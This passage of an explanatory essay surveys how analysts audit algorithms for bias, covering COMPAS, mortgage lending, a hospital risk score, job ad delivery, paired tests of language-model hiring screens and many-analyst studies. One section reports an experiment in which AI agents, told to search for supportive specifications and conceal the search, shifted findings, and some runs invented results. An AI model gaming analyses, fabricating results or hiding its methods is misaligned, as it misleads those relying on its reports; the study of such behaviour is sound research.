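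That gap appears to mean that COMPAS underestimates the risk of low-scoring Black defendants, which is nearly the opposite of ProPublica's complaint. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and social support may explain the gap. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could also produce it, in which case the error would be in the measured outcome rather than the score.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, used three methods for estimating causal effects. The first gives more weight to people who are rare in their group, the second matches similar people, and the third uses machine learning to compare people within many small categories. The researchers conclude that Black people receive risk scores 12% to 19% higher than people who are otherwise alike, including in criminal history.

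However, the article's list of variables doesn't include a count of prior offences. It includes custody status, legal status and marital status, which are poor substitutes. Matching and machine learning can compare people more flexibly than a regression, but they can't adjust for a missing variable. The same methods put married people's scores about 31% to 33% below those of similar unmarried people. An effect that large probably reflects unmeasured differences in criminal history or way of life. The list also includes a recommended supervision level. If that recommendation was based on the score, controlling for it would hide part of the racial gap. The estimates of that gap could therefore be too high or too low.

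The data contain 60,789 records, split almost evenly among scores for reoffending, violence and failure to appear in court, so they probably cover about 20,000 assessments with three scores each. Treating each record as a separate person would overstate the precision of an analysis.

*Technical Report* (2026) predicts reoffending from sex, race and age alone, leaving out criminal history because prior offences are a mediator between race and reoffending. This is reasonable for describing the total difference between groups, but it would not show whether COMPAS gives different scores to people with the same record.

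The same analysis shows that the choice of reference group can affect which coefficients look significant. Each coefficient compares one group with the reference group, such as men aged 25 to 45. The researchers tried all 24 possible reference groups and kept the one that gave the largest number of significant coefficients. This choice doesn't change the model's predictions, so the additional significant coefficients don't add evidence.

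Age may also be an improper basis for some decisions. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether a risk score predicts a person's youth better than it predicts reoffending. COMPAS failed this test, as did a simple model the researchers trained on the same records. An auditor worried about age discrimination would therefore hesitate to control for age, while an auditor of racial bias has to model age as accurately as possible.

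### Mortgage decisions with and without credit scores

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute had data on defendants' ages and disagreed about how to use it, whereas mortgage auditors have disagreed about credit scores, which are missing from the public data. US lenders must report mortgage applications to the government, including each applicant's race, but the CFPB removes credit scores from the public version to protect applicants' privacy.

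Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner (2021) analysed more than two million mortgage applications from 2019 in *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, an investigation for the news organisation The Markup. They controlled for 17 factors, including income, debt and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants. The figure was 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latino applicants.

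Lenders' trade groups replied that the analysis lacked credit scores, which every lender considers. The omitted-variable formula can be used to estimate how much of the gap credit scores would explain. Suppose that lenders reject 6% of white applicants and 11% of similar Black applicants, a gap of five percentage points. If the Black applicants' credit scores are 50 points lower on average, and each ten-point drop raises the chance of rejection by 0.7 percentage points, credit scores explain 3.5 of the five percentage points. The objection is therefore plausible, but testing it requires the actual difference in scores and its effect on rejections. The Markup noted that the CFPB, which has the scores, had found that controlling for them did not eliminate the disparities.

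Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo had access to the confidential data as Federal Reserve economists, so they could produce better numbers. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (*Journal of Finance*, 2025) uses applications from 2018 and 2019. The data include credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, programs that assess whether a loan meets the standards of government-backed mortgage bodies such as Fannie Mae. These programs don't receive the applicant's race.

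The economists found that differences in recorded risk explained most of the racial gaps in rejections, leaving a gap of one to two percentage points. If lenders reject 6% of white applicants, a two-point gap would make similar minority applicants about a third more likely to be rejected. The Markup's figure for Black applicants was 80%. The two studies used different samples and methods, so credit scores may not account for all of the difference between their results.

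The economists also used the automated recommendations to look for missing variables. A program that isn't given applicants' race should make the same recommendation for applicants who match on every input. When the economists held the recorded risk factors fixed, the programs still recommended approval less often for minority applicants. The programs must therefore have been using information that the economists lacked and that differed between the groups. Loan officers could have been responding to the same information, so at least some of the remaining gap of one to two points probably isn't unequal treatment by lenders.

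This is strong evidence about whether loan officers treat applicants differently because of race, but weaker evidence about whether the mortgage system as a whole is fair. The program's recommendation, like rank at Swarthmore, could be a tainted variable. If Fannie Mae's software gave too much weight to some feature of a credit file, the loan officer would be following a biased recommendation.

Controlling for the credit score raises the same question. The score predicts default, so leaving it out would exaggerate the disparity. But the scores that mortgage lenders have traditionally used count repaid conventional loans in a borrower's favor and usually leave out rent paid on time. Someone whose family never had access to ordinary credit can therefore be a safe borrower with little credit history.

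In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their credit files contain less information. In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the disparities in approval rates. An auditor who controls for the credit score would count none of that part of the gap as bias.

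An auditor could therefore report one gap without the credit score, one with it, and a third that adjusts only for estimated default risk, as in the New York police study. The third would require repayment records, which lenders have only for the people they approved. The federal rule on credit discrimination dropped disparate impact in July 2026, so the narrower question that the Federal Reserve economists asked now matters more under that law.

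Whichever controls an auditor chooses, statistical significance is a poor guide to whether the remaining gap matters, because with millions of applications even a tiny gap is significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proposes testing whether the gap is larger than a tolerance chosen in advance, instead of whether it is exactly zero. A gap of one to two percentage points could fail with a tolerance of half a point but would pass with a tolerance of three. The law or a regulator would have to set the tolerance, because it can't be derived from the data.

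### Comparing illness instead of cost

An auditor can choose sound controls and still miss a disparity by comparing the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) describes an example. US hospitals used a commercial score to pick patients for a programme that gave people with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. The score did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically.

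The researchers had the score's inputs, the scores themselves and patients' later records, a combination that outside auditors rarely get. They compared about 6,000 Black patients with 43,500 white patients at each level of the score:

| Outcome compared at the same score | Result |
|---|---|
| Medical costs in the following year | About the same for both groups |
| Chronic illnesses at the cut-off for the programme | 4.8 for Black patients, 3.8 for white patients |

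The developer had trained the score to predict costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who used costs as the outcome would have concluded that the score was unbiased. But hospitals were using it to find patients who needed more care, and at the same score Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

Both results hold because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Some Black patients had less access to care, and doctors may also have treated them differently. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to have the same predicted cost.

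Illness is a better measure of need than cost, but the count of chronic illnesses comes from diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed. If this affected Black patients more, the true gap would be larger than the reported one. The researchers also checked laboratory results and blood pressure, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Neither measure shows who would benefit most from the programme, which a hospital would ideally want to know.

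The size of the correction depends on how an analyst makes it. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group in a model that predicted costs and 26.7% in one that predicted chronic illness. Both analyses support the finding of bias, but an auditor who reported only the simulation would suggest a much larger change than a better prediction target would produce.

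The researchers shared their results with the developer, which confirmed them by repeating the analysis on its own national data. A revised score that combined predictions of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. The parties could settle the matter fairly easily because both accepted a second measure of the outcome.

COMPAS auditors have no measure of crime comparable to a blood test for illness. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrests are a biased substitute for crime, much as costs were for illness, and point out that reliable records show only whom the police arrest, not who commits crimes. An auditor of a criminal risk score can therefore describe how biased arrests might distort the result, but can't check the result against actual offending.

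### Job advertisements and who is qualified

Outside auditors of an advertising platform have neither the inputs nor the individual decisions. An employer pays to reach an audience, and the platform's software chooses which members of it see the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested how Facebook makes this choice by running ads aimed at the same broad audience. The people shown ads for lumber industry jobs were about 90% male, while those shown ads for supermarket cashier jobs were about 85% female.

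Those figures show a large raw disparity. But a platform could reply that more of the men in the audience were qualified for lumber work, and US law lets employers aim ads at qualified people. The researchers couldn't adjust for qualifications because Facebook reports only totals for each ad.

Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann (2021) found a way to control for qualifications without measuring them. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, they ran pairs of ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differed by sex. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers are almost all men, and at Instacart, where more than half are women. Both ads ran at the same time, with the same budget and audience. The researchers then calculated

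skew = (share of women among people who saw the first ad) − (share of women among people who saw the second ad).

If the same people are qualified for both jobs, comparing the two job ads cancels out differences between men and women in qualifications and platform use, as well as competition from other advertisers for women's attention. Suppose each ad reaches 5,000 people, and women make up 50% of the audience for Instacart's ad and 45% for Domino's. The five-point gap is about five times its standard error, so neither chance nor qualifications can explain it.

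On Facebook, the researchers found significant skew for delivery drivers, software engineers and sales staff. In each pair, the ad for the company or product with more female staff reached relatively more women. They found no such skew on LinkedIn. Facebook's software therefore seemed to reproduce the make-up of each workforce without being asked to by the employer.

The result depends on how alike the two jobs are. An Instacart driver also picks groceries from the shelves, and a Domino's driver works from a restaurant, so some people might be better suited to one job than the other. Such differences seem unlikely to produce the same pattern in three quite different occupations. Men and women may also differ in how interested they are in the two companies. That could explain why the software learned to show them different ads, but it wouldn't mean they were differently qualified.

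The paired design can also miss bias, because a shortfall of women common to both ads cancels out along with the effect of qualifications. If women are half of the qualified drivers and the platform shows both ads to an audience that is only 30% female, the skew is zero and the platform passes. The lack of skew on LinkedIn is therefore evidence that it didn't treat the two employers' ads differently, but it is little evidence of whether women saw their fair share of job ads overall. An unpaired test would detect the shortfall but couldn't rule out qualifications as the cause.

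Imana and his co-authors later applied the method to race. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), they paired for-profit college ads with public college ads and found that Meta, which owns Facebook, showed the for-profit ads to relatively more Black users. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2025), the same team showed that errors in estimated race can hide real skew, and proposed a correction based on the expected error rate.

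These audits establish that the platform's choices produced a difference the employer didn't request. They can't show which part of the software was responsible, because a prediction about who will click, a history of biased clicks and direct use of a person's sex could all produce the same totals. They also can't show how many women would have applied if they had seen the ad. To find that out, a researcher would need the platform's records of who was eligible to see each ad, what it predicted about them and what they did next.

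## Controlled tests that change only the applicant's identity

An outsider who can't obtain a system's records may still be able to send it applications. In a paired test, a researcher submits the same application under two names, such as one that suggests a white applicant and one that suggests a Black applicant, and compares the responses. The car-dealership experiment was a similar test done in person. Written tests are easier to control because two résumés can be identical except for the name, while two testers always differ a little in manner.

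A paired test needs no control variables because every application appears once in each version. The group difference in the omitted-variable formula is therefore zero for education, experience and everything else on the page, including qualities that nobody could measure.

Tests on human employers take a lot of work, while a language model will answer as many applications as a researcher can pay for. In a well-known study described by Vecchione and colleagues, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements by fax and mail. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications each, or more than 670,000 applications, for the comparison by race alone. For each application, the model saw a real US job posting and an invented applicant, and replied "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Researchers can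 also automate the writing of résumés. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes AI agents that generate résumés and then variants that each change one demographic trait.

Pairs that get the same answer cancel out, which makes the test precise. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It chose only the white applicant in 953 of them and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.1 percentage points, more than 13 times its standard error. The average can also hide a lot of arbitrary treatment. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black applicants by three percentage points overall, but it chose only the white applicant in about 1,460 of the 3,643 pairs where its answers differed.

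### Teacher applications scored by eight models

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They gave a model the job requirements and each applicant's résumé and interview transcript, and asked it to rate the applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

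The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed the names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. To check that the changes worked, they asked the models to identify each applicant's race and sex. The answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time in most cases.

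The eight models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, though the racial gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. The differences were at most about 0.2 standard deviations, or less than a fifth of a point on the five-point scale.

The pattern persisted each time the researchers changed the prompt for GPT-3.5. They reworded the instructions four times, left out the interviews, and told the model to follow EEOC guidance. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race.

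### Why other audits found different gaps

Several newer audits used similar methods but reached different results. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added details about the employer to the prompt. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared hiring decisions with recommended pay. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate salaries. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) had five recent models rate, accept and rank applicants.

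| Audit | Outcome | Whom the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Hiring rating | Women and, in general, minority applicants |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Phone interview | White and male applicants |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Phone interview | Black and female applicants, or nobody |
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview | Black and female applicants, by up to 12 points |
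| *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* | Hiring and pay | Women for hiring, men for pay |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Men, by 1% to 3% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating, decision and ranking | Nobody, after correction for multiple tests |

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal in their results to changes in how developers train models after 2023. But Gaebler and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women and minority applicants, so the model's age can't be the whole explanation. One study used long applications for teaching jobs and a five-point scale, while the other used short profiles for entry-level corporate jobs and a yes-or-no answer. The studies may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5. Neither shows which of these differences mattered.

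Audits disagree about gender partly because they measure different outcomes. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar a man would get. The same models would therefore appear biased against men in an audit of hiring alone and against women in an audit of pay alone.

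The prompt also affects the result, mainly when it changes the task rather than just the wording. Karvonen and Marks found little bias with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. Gaps appeared when they kept those instructions but added a company's name and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Strict screening may reveal more bias because the model has to choose between nearly equal candidates, so a small preference can change more decisions than when it accepts most people under either name.

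Vohra and Ravikiran give the strongest evidence that some reported gaps come from the test itself. They reused profiles from *AgentFairBench* (2026), which found that white male names scored lowest but warned that this result might not replicate. In 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Black names still scored 0.047 points higher than white names on the five-point hiring scale, so a slight preference in the same direction is plausible. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any demographic difference in the rankings.

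Their study also shows how easily confounding can return. In one reworded version of the test, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white names. But the researchers had used only part of their data, and in that part the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

In side-by-side comparisons, the models always ranked otherwise identical applications equally, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what the request was for, they usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. These ties are weak evidence of how a model would choose between applicants whose qualifications differ, so Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on applications of varying quality.

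### What a name carries with it

A paired test removes the need for control variables, but the researcher still has to decide what to change and what to hold fixed. A name can signal income, education and citizenship as well as race, which is one of Kohler-Hausmann's objections to such tests. Suppose a model ignores race but takes five points off for names it associates with low incomes. If those names make up 60% of the Black names on a researcher's list and 20% of the white names, the test will show a racial gap of two points. If the two groups of names were matched on this association, the gap would be zero. But if real Black applicants have such names more often than white applicants do, matching also removes from the test a disadvantage that Black applicants would face.

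Using many names makes it less likely that a few unusual ones decide the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each combination of race and sex, and gives men and women of the same race the same surnames. But using many names doesn't separate the effects of race and class if the names chosen for different races also suggest different classes.

The comparison group also matters. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones that had no name. One model rated an underqualified applicant lower with either a male or a female name than with no name. An audit that compared only male and female names could miss that penalty.

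Names are also only one way to signal a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. Names and earlier conversations produced little average difference between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced a gap. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the direction of the gap depended on the signal. The study did not test job applications, but its results suggest that an audit that finds no gap using names might find one using other signals of race.

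### When the test holds too much fixed

Keita and colleagues measured how much such a choice can matter. In their main test, the male and female versions of a résumé had the same work history, education and skills, but different names and different descriptions. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man a "technical" professional and "technical lead". For 300 of the résumés, the researchers also swapped the descriptions, so that they could change the identity and the wording separately. These are the increases in estimated salary when the model played an ordinary recruiter:

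| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama | 1.3% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Mistral | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | 1.0% | 0.6% |

For GPT-4o-mini, an auditor would find no significant gap if the descriptions were held fixed, but a gap in favour of men if they were allowed to vary. If referees and applicants describe women's work in warmer and less assertive terms, holding the wording fixed hides a disadvantage that women would face. But a technical lead and a people manager may do different jobs, in which case the wording is a legitimate reason for different pay. The main gap remained positive in 48 analyses of the salary data, but none could settle this because the name and the description had changed together.

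College raises the same difficulty. Karvonen and Marks took résumés without names and added membership in an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models treated the two groups differently. In Gaebler and colleagues' test, the college had no connection to the applicant's race, so a model that marked down graduates of historically Black colleges could have passed the test.

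Suppose a model takes ten points off for a gap in employment, which 30% of women and 10% of men have. The penalty lowers women's average score by two points more than men's, but changing the name on a résumé doesn't change its score. A paired test that changes only the name correctly finds that the model doesn't respond to it. The test provides little evidence about disparate impact, because it holds fixed the employment gaps that put women at a disadvantage.

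Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to measure these routes separately. They object that swapping names can create combinations of traits that are unrealistic, so they built about 60,800 résumés from US population data, in which schooling, experience, names and addresses vary together roughly as they do among real workers. After eight models had scored the résumés, the researchers divided the effect of a protected attribute into three parts:

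total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through name and address.

They treat the second part as potentially lawful and the third as a form of redlining. Reporting the parts separately is more informative than reporting a single gap, but someone still has to assign each trait to a part. The researchers describe their division as only one plausible choice. They count education as a qualification, which the workers at Duke Power would have disputed, since the diploma requirement there had little to do with the job.

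### A correction that only seemed to work

Experiments on employers can also provide better data for auditing a model. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025) used data from an earlier study of age discrimination, in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 US job openings. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged around 30 but 14% of those aged around 50 or 65, although their résumés showed comparable skills. Sariola, Button and colleagues trained two models to copy these decisions, as a company might if it automated its screening.

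The researchers then tried a standard correction, which randomly deletes rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. To test it, they measured how often the model would call back applicants whom employers had rejected. For a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, this false alarm rate was 3.1 percentage points lower for younger applicants than for older ones. The correction seemed to have replaced the bias against older applicants with a slight bias against younger ones.

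However, this test treated the employers' biased decisions as correct. It counted a false alarm when the model called back a strong older applicant whom the employer had unfairly rejected, but not when the model and the employer both called back a weak young applicant.

Because the invented résumés were comparable across the two age groups, the groups' callback rates should have been equal. The researchers estimated which decisions depended most on age, then changed some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and some older applicants' rejections to callbacks until the rates matched. Measured against these repaired decisions, the random forest's false alarm rate was 4.2 percentage points higher for younger applicants, and a neural network's was 9.5 points higher. The paper's abstract reports the second figure as a disparity of about 10%. When the researchers also repaired the training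 data, the random forest's gap fell to 1.7 points.

The reversal is good evidence that a model can look fair only because the auditor judged it against biased decisions. The size of the gap is less certain, because the experiment shows how the callback rates should compare but not which individuals deserved a callback. A different way of choosing which decisions to repair could therefore give a different figure. The models were also only slightly better than chance at predicting callbacks, and the data cover one kind of discrimination in four occupations.

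Ordinary hiring records would add another difficulty, because the groups' qualifications can differ. Sariola and colleagues simulated this by selecting data in which 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill employers valued. The corrected neural network disadvantaged younger applicants by 11 points when judged by the original decisions, but older applicants by 27 points when judged by the repaired ones.

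### Testing one decision at a time

An average gap doesn't tell a rejected applicant whether their own result would have been different. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a way to find out. The auditor divides a system's inputs into merit features and protected attributes or their proxies. A program then resets the second set to the values of the favoured group and scores the person again:

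shift = original score − score after the reset.

A negative shift means the protected attributes and proxies lowered the score. The method flags a decision if the reset changes the outcome. In one example, a model gave a woman a score of 28.1 and rejected her, but after the reset she scored 66.3, enough to pass.

The auditor's list of merit features works like a list of control variables. Barach trained a model on census records to predict who had a high income, as a stand-in for hiring, and counted education and weekly working hours as merit features. The model selected women at 0.078 times the rate for men. Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio to 0.449, which was still far below four-fifths because the merit features also differed between men and women. An auditor who thought working hours partly reflected discrimination could move them to the list of proxies, and might then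 flag different decisions by the same model.

Barach reports that the method identified biased decisions better than flagging everyone in a disadvantaged group, scoring 0.963 against 0.672, where 0.5 is chance. But the study defines a biased decision as one that the reset changes, so this result can't show whether the auditor chose the right proxies.

The reset values also need checking. According to the article, the method uses the favoured group's values, yet the reset lowered the average man's score by about 7.5 points. Resetting a man's sex to male can't lower his score, so either another attribute caused the fall or the program used different values from those described. The method would be harder to apply to a résumé, where signs of race or sex can appear throughout the text. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could often infer both even after the researchers removed names and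 pronouns.

### Comparing paired tests with observational audits

Gaebler and colleagues provide an unusually direct comparison, because they also calculated impact ratios for GPT-3.5's ratings of the original, unaltered applications. The result depended on the rating an applicant needed to pass:

| Rating needed to pass | Women and men | Black or Hispanic and white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Women passed more often | Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often |
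| 4 or 5 | Nearly equal | White applicants passed more often |
| 3, 4 or 5 | Nearly equal | Nearly equal |

With only 801 applicants, the ratios are imprecise. At the highest threshold, they agree with the paired test, in which GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants. At the middle threshold, the racial gap points the other way. The two results are compatible, because the observational gap also includes every other difference between the applicants:

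raw gap = effect of the changed identity signals + effect of everything else that differs between the groups.

A model can rate a Black applicant slightly higher than an otherwise identical white applicant and still pass a smaller share of Black applicants than white applicants overall. Removing names and pronouns from the applications barely changed the impact ratios. This suggests that these signals explained little of the raw gaps, though the model may still have inferred race and sex from the rest of the text.

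The two kinds of audit can differ even more in their results when a system never sees a name. The pymetrics models scored people on their game results, so a test that changed only the name would have missed the adverse impact that the observational audit found. To trace its cause with a paired test, a researcher would have to change the game results and know which differences in play were relevant to the job.

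## Experiments that vary the analyst's choices

Arcidiacono and Card analyzed the same admissions data but worked for opposing sides, so their disagreement doesn't show how much neutral analysts would differ. Researchers can measure that by giving the same data and question to many analysts with no stake in the answer.

### Twenty-nine teams and one football dataset

For *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) recruited 29 teams to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and their encounters with 3,147 referees. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

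Each result is an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Because red cards are rare, the median means that the darkest-skinned players got about 31% more of them per game. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant effect.

Both the range and the 20–9 split exaggerate the disagreement. Of the 29 estimates, 24 were between 1.02 and 1.48. The highest was so imprecise that its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66. Two teams near the middle had similar estimates, 1.21 and 1.25, but only the team with 1.25 reported a significant effect.

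Some of the disagreement came from how teams calculated their standard errors. The same players and referees appear many times in the file, so the records aren't independent. Four of the five teams that ignored this found a significant effect, compared with four of the eight that accounted for it with clustered standard errors. Two of the teams that ignored the repetition reported intervals of 1.20 to 1.21 and 1.70 to 1.72, which can't both be right if the teams were estimating the same thing.

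### How far control variables explained the range

The 29 teams used 21 different sets of control variables. All of them accounted for the number of games played. The most common additions were the player's position, height and weight. Grouping the teams by how many controls they added gives a rough pattern:

| Added controls | Teams | Odds ratios | Teams with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
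| None | 3 | 1.38 to 1.71 | 3 |
| One to four | 20 | 0.89 to 2.93 | 15 |
| Six or seven | 6 | 1.12 to 1.34 | 2 |

Teams with many controls tended to find smaller effects, and most of them found no significant effect. But the number of controls explains only part of the range of estimates. Eight teams added two controls, and their estimates still ran from 0.89 to 1.48. Each team also chose its own statistical model, so the experiment can't show how much of the variation came from the controls.

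One team's leader noticed that adjusting for two controls, a player's league and club, seemed to explain why some teams had found no significant effect. The file listed each player's league and club only at the time of data collection, while the red cards came from his whole career. A player sent off in Spain could therefore be listed as playing in England. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, then let each team decide which version to submit.

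Estimates varied about as much among the nine teams with the most statistical expertise as among the others, so choosing better analysts would not have removed the disagreement. Of those nine teams, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others. Analyses that other teams rated highly had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest. The team leaders' initial beliefs about referees were not significantly related to their teams' results.

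The question was also open to interpretation. One team could test whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, which needs few controls, while another could test whether referees treat similar players differently, which needs more. Both teams could be right even if they reported different numbers.

The data didn't describe the fouls, so no choice of controls could settle whether referees were biased. By the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that the relationship was positive but its cause was unknown. On a seven-point scale, they rated their agreement at 4.2 on average with the view that unrecorded factors such as players' behaviour explained the relationship, and at 3.4 with the view that referee bias did.

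### AI agents as analysts

Human analysts choose their own methods, so an experimenter can't easily change one influence on them at a time. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) changed one influence at a time with AI agents built on four language models. The agents analysed the football data, data from a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and an election survey on television news and political views. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate for each dataset, so the agents couldn't disagree about what the question meant.

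The agents completed 4,946 runs. A separate AI reviewer read the full record of each run and judged 3,303 (67%) valid. It rejected runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or left out the uncertainty.

The researchers also varied the instructions. They gave some agents neutral instructions and told others that the hypothesis was probably false or probably true. In two further versions, they told agents to search for the specification that best supported the hypothesis and present it as the main result. In the more extreme of these, they also told agents not to mention this in their reports. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme instructions than under the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points for the election survey and 66 points for the programming trial.

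For the football data, the increase was between those two figures. Agents that were told to search reported smaller p-values, while a sceptical or enthusiastic tone made little difference. The agents also differed in which type of regression they used, how they calculated standard errors and how they dealt with red cards being so rare.

Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the written specification from one of the human teams that had analysed the football data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around that team's original figure, so the details missing from its report mattered little. However, the football study is well known, and in pilot runs some agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. The reviewer screened for this, but a model that already knows the published answer isn't a fully independent analyst.

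The contrast between tone and search is the most useful result for someone commissioning an audit. A company that tells its analyst it expects its software to be fair may do little harm, but one that asks the analyst to keep trying specifications until the gap disappears could change the finding. The agents were searching for an effect rather than the absence of one, so the second claim is an inference, though a reasonable one.

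Reviewing the runs narrowed the gap in results between the instructions but did not close it. The reviewer rejected more than half of the runs by agents that were told to search, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. The reviewer was one of the four models that had done the analyses, so it may have missed the same flaws they did. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently to such instructions.

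### When one choice causes most of the disagreement

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents based on Anthropic's Claude models ten years of stock-market data and six questions about how the market had changed. For the change in trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. The typical agent found growth of 6.1% a year if it used dollars and a fall of 4.6% a year if it used shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates covered at most 0.25 points.

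A single choice explained 88% of the variation on another question and 62% on a third, but at most about 20% on the remaining three. Analysts can therefore disagree mainly because of one choice, but often several choices contribute.

The agents then received written reviews from other agents and revised their work. Although 42% of them changed what they measured, their estimates remained about as spread out as before. Next, the agents read the five top-rated reports, and the spread among agents using the same kind of measure fell by 80% to 99%, mostly because the agents imitated what they read. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

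Agreement between AI analysts can also reflect a shared habit. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend. None calculated relative changes, although 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had done so. Gao and Xiao note that the wording of their instructions to the agents may have encouraged this choice. Either way, if a company ran 150 copies of one model on its hiring data and got the same answer each time, it would not have 150 independent audits.

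### How a multiverse analysis works

An auditor doesn't need many analysts to find out how much these choices matter. In a multiverse analysis, one analyst runs every defensible specification and reports the whole range of results. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps:

1. List every decision that could have gone differently.
2. Find the legitimate alternatives for each decision.
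3. Combine them, and remove combinations that are implausible or invalid.
4. Run the analysis for each combination that remains.

Take an audit of whether a company underpays women. The auditor lists four decisions with two options each:

- The sample can include all staff or only those with at least a year's service.
- Pay can include bonuses or leave them out.
- Experience can enter the regression as a straight line or in bands.
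- The auditor can control for managers' ratings or not.

That makes 16 combinations. Managers rate people only after a year, so the four combinations that include both newer staff and ratings are impossible, which leaves 12.

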